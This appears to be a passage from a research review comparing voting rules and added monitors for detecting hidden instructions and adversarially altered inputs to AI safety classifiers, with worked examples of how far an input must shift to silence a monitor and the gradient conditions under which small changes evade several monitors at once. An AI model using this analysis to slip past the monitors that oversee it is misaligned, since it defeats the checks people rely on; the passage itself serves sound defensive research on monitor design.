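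Better detectors helped more than a different voting rule, at least against familiar changes. After training on examples of every kind of change, a single model detected 99% of altered spam on average, with a false-positive rate of 0.8%. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the model's extra training examples came from the training set or the test set, so this result may be too favourable. The minority rule was more useful against unfamiliar changes. A model trained on only two kinds of change detected 80% of spam altered by the hardest kind, which it had not seen, and combining it with two other models under the minority rule raised this to 89%.

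### How far a voting ensemble can be pushed

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise result about the geometry of voting. The paper's system, AEGIS, checks outside text, such as a web page that an AI agent reads, for hidden instructions. It places a linear probe on each of several layers. In one version, each probe votes, and the system raises an alarm if at least Γ vote yes.

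For a harmless input, each probe's radius is the distance from the activations to that probe's boundary. The proof shows that no shift shorter than the Γ-th smallest radius can cause a false alarm, because such a shift crosses at most Γ − 1 boundaries and an alarm needs Γ votes. The guaranteed distance is therefore an order statistic, a value picked by its rank in a sorted list.

The theorem covers only harmless inputs altered to trigger a false alarm, but the same reasoning extends to harmful inputs altered to avoid an alarm. If all L probes vote yes on a harmful input, the alarm stops only when at least L − Γ + 1 of them change their vote, so the guaranteed distance is the (L − Γ + 1)-th smallest radius. Suppose seven probes have radii of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.5, both for a harmless input below every threshold and for a harmful input above every threshold.

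| Votes needed | Harmless input: distance safe from a false alarm | Harmful input: distance safe from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (OR) | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| 4 (majority) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 (AND) | 2.5 | 0.2 |

With fixed thresholds, the number of votes needed only moves protection from one error to the other.

Chen and colleagues state that the radius is exact, but their proof shows only that it is a lower bound. A single shift has to cross several boundaries at once, and when the probes point in different directions, that shift can be longer than the radius. The proof also assumes the same shift to the activations at every layer, while a real change of text affects each layer differently. Finally, the proof applies only to counted votes, whereas AEGIS by default adds up the probes' standardised scores.

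If the shift is the same at every layer, adding up the probes' scores gives a single flat boundary. The distance to it is exactly the gap between the total score and the threshold, divided by the length of the sum of the probes' scaled weight vectors. Similar probes have weight vectors that add up to a longer vector, so a smaller shift is enough to cross the boundary.

Matching false-positive rates across operators can reverse the ranking in the last column. Suppose each probe's score on harmless inputs is normally distributed and independent of the others, and the builder allows an overall false-positive rate of 1%. With seven probes, an OR then requires each threshold to be 2.98 standard deviations above the harmless average. A majority vote requires a threshold of only 1.07 standard deviations above it, and an AND requires one 0.05 below it.

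| Harmful input's scores, in standard deviations | OR | Majority | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven at 4 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Six at 4 and one at 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 |

AND is the hardest rule to evade when every probe responds strongly, and a majority vote is hardest when one probe responds weakly. If only one of the seven probes responds at all, OR is the only rule that keeps the monitor a useful distance from being silenced. The spam detectors might also rank differently at equal false-positive rates, but some responded so weakly to altered messages that an AND of all seven would probably still do badly.

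### Detectors that fail together

A vote counts three wrong answers as three pieces of evidence even if they have one cause. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six detectors that label objects in aerial images. In its simulated attack, three of the six give the same wrong label to a chosen share of the objects.

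The table compares the average F1 scores, over 15 test sets, of a plurality vote, in which the most common label wins, and a consistency-based method, which decides which detectors to trust for which classes. The consistency-based method tries to label as many objects as possible while keeping the number of conflicting labels within a limit, and settles remaining conflicts by confidence.

| Method | No attack | 90% of objects attacked |
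|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Consistency-based | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The consistency-based method lost less, but its score still fell by a third. It works by finding disagreements between detectors, so it could not detect a mistake that every detector made. The test was also easier than real use, because Leiva and colleagues first removed every detection that matched no real object, which requires knowing the correct answers.

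Their method contains an exception of the kind discussed above, because it accepts a label only if a second classifier has not flagged it as an error. These error detectors averaged 74% precision, so about one flag in four fell on a correct label. The simulated attack changed labels but did not try to trigger flags, so the results don't show how the method would cope with an adversary who did.

### What an additional monitor adds

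*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) measured how much each additional monitor adds to an OR. The test used 49 inputs that had been altered until a safety classifier scored them as safe. Other classifiers scored the same inputs, and an alarm went off if any of their scores differed enough from the first classifier's.

| Additional monitors | Altered inputs detected |
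|---|---|
| Best one | 46 of 49 (93.9%) |
| Best two | 48 of 49 (98.0%) |
| Three | 48 of 49 (98.0%) |

Each monitor kept the same threshold as others were added, and each raised false alarms on about 5% of clean inputs. Two monitors together can therefore raise false alarms on up to 10% of clean inputs, or 9.75% if their errors are independent, and three on up to 15%. Adding the second monitor caught two more cases but may have nearly doubled the false alarms. Leong notes that a builder who wants to keep the overall rate fixed would have to lower each monitor's false alarm rate.

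Adding the third monitor didn't improve detection, and Leong takes this as a sign that the monitors tend to miss the same inputs, but the numbers are too small to show this clearly. The second monitor alone detected 75.5%, so two monitors would together detect about 98.5% if their misses were independent, which is almost exactly the observed share.

The paper also analyses, for any number of monitors, when a small change can lower the first classifier's score without setting off an alarm. Let gᵢ be the difference between monitor i's score and the first classifier's score. Only monitors whose difference has already reached its limit restrict the next small change. No such change can make progress, to a first approximation, if the gradient of the first classifier's score equals

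−(μ₁s₁∇g₁ + μ₂s₂∇g₂ + …),

where the sum runs over those monitors, each μ is zero or positive, and each s is +1 or −1 depending on whether the difference is at its upper or lower limit. In other words, every direction that would lower the classifier's score would also push at least one difference past its limit.

An added monitor helps meet this condition only if it blocks a direction the others leave open, so a monitor far from its limit or a copy of an existing one adds nothing. The condition is local, so a larger change to the text may still evade the monitors. Leong did not test whether the condition holds at the points that an actual evasion attempt reaches, and the experiments did not establish that evasion takes more effort as the number of monitors grows.

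When concept detectors are joined by OR and two of them tie for the maximum score, a small change lowers the result only if it lowers both scores. Some small change can do this unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. Adding a detector can therefore mean that evasion requires a larger change, but two detectors will rarely prevent every small change from lowering the result.
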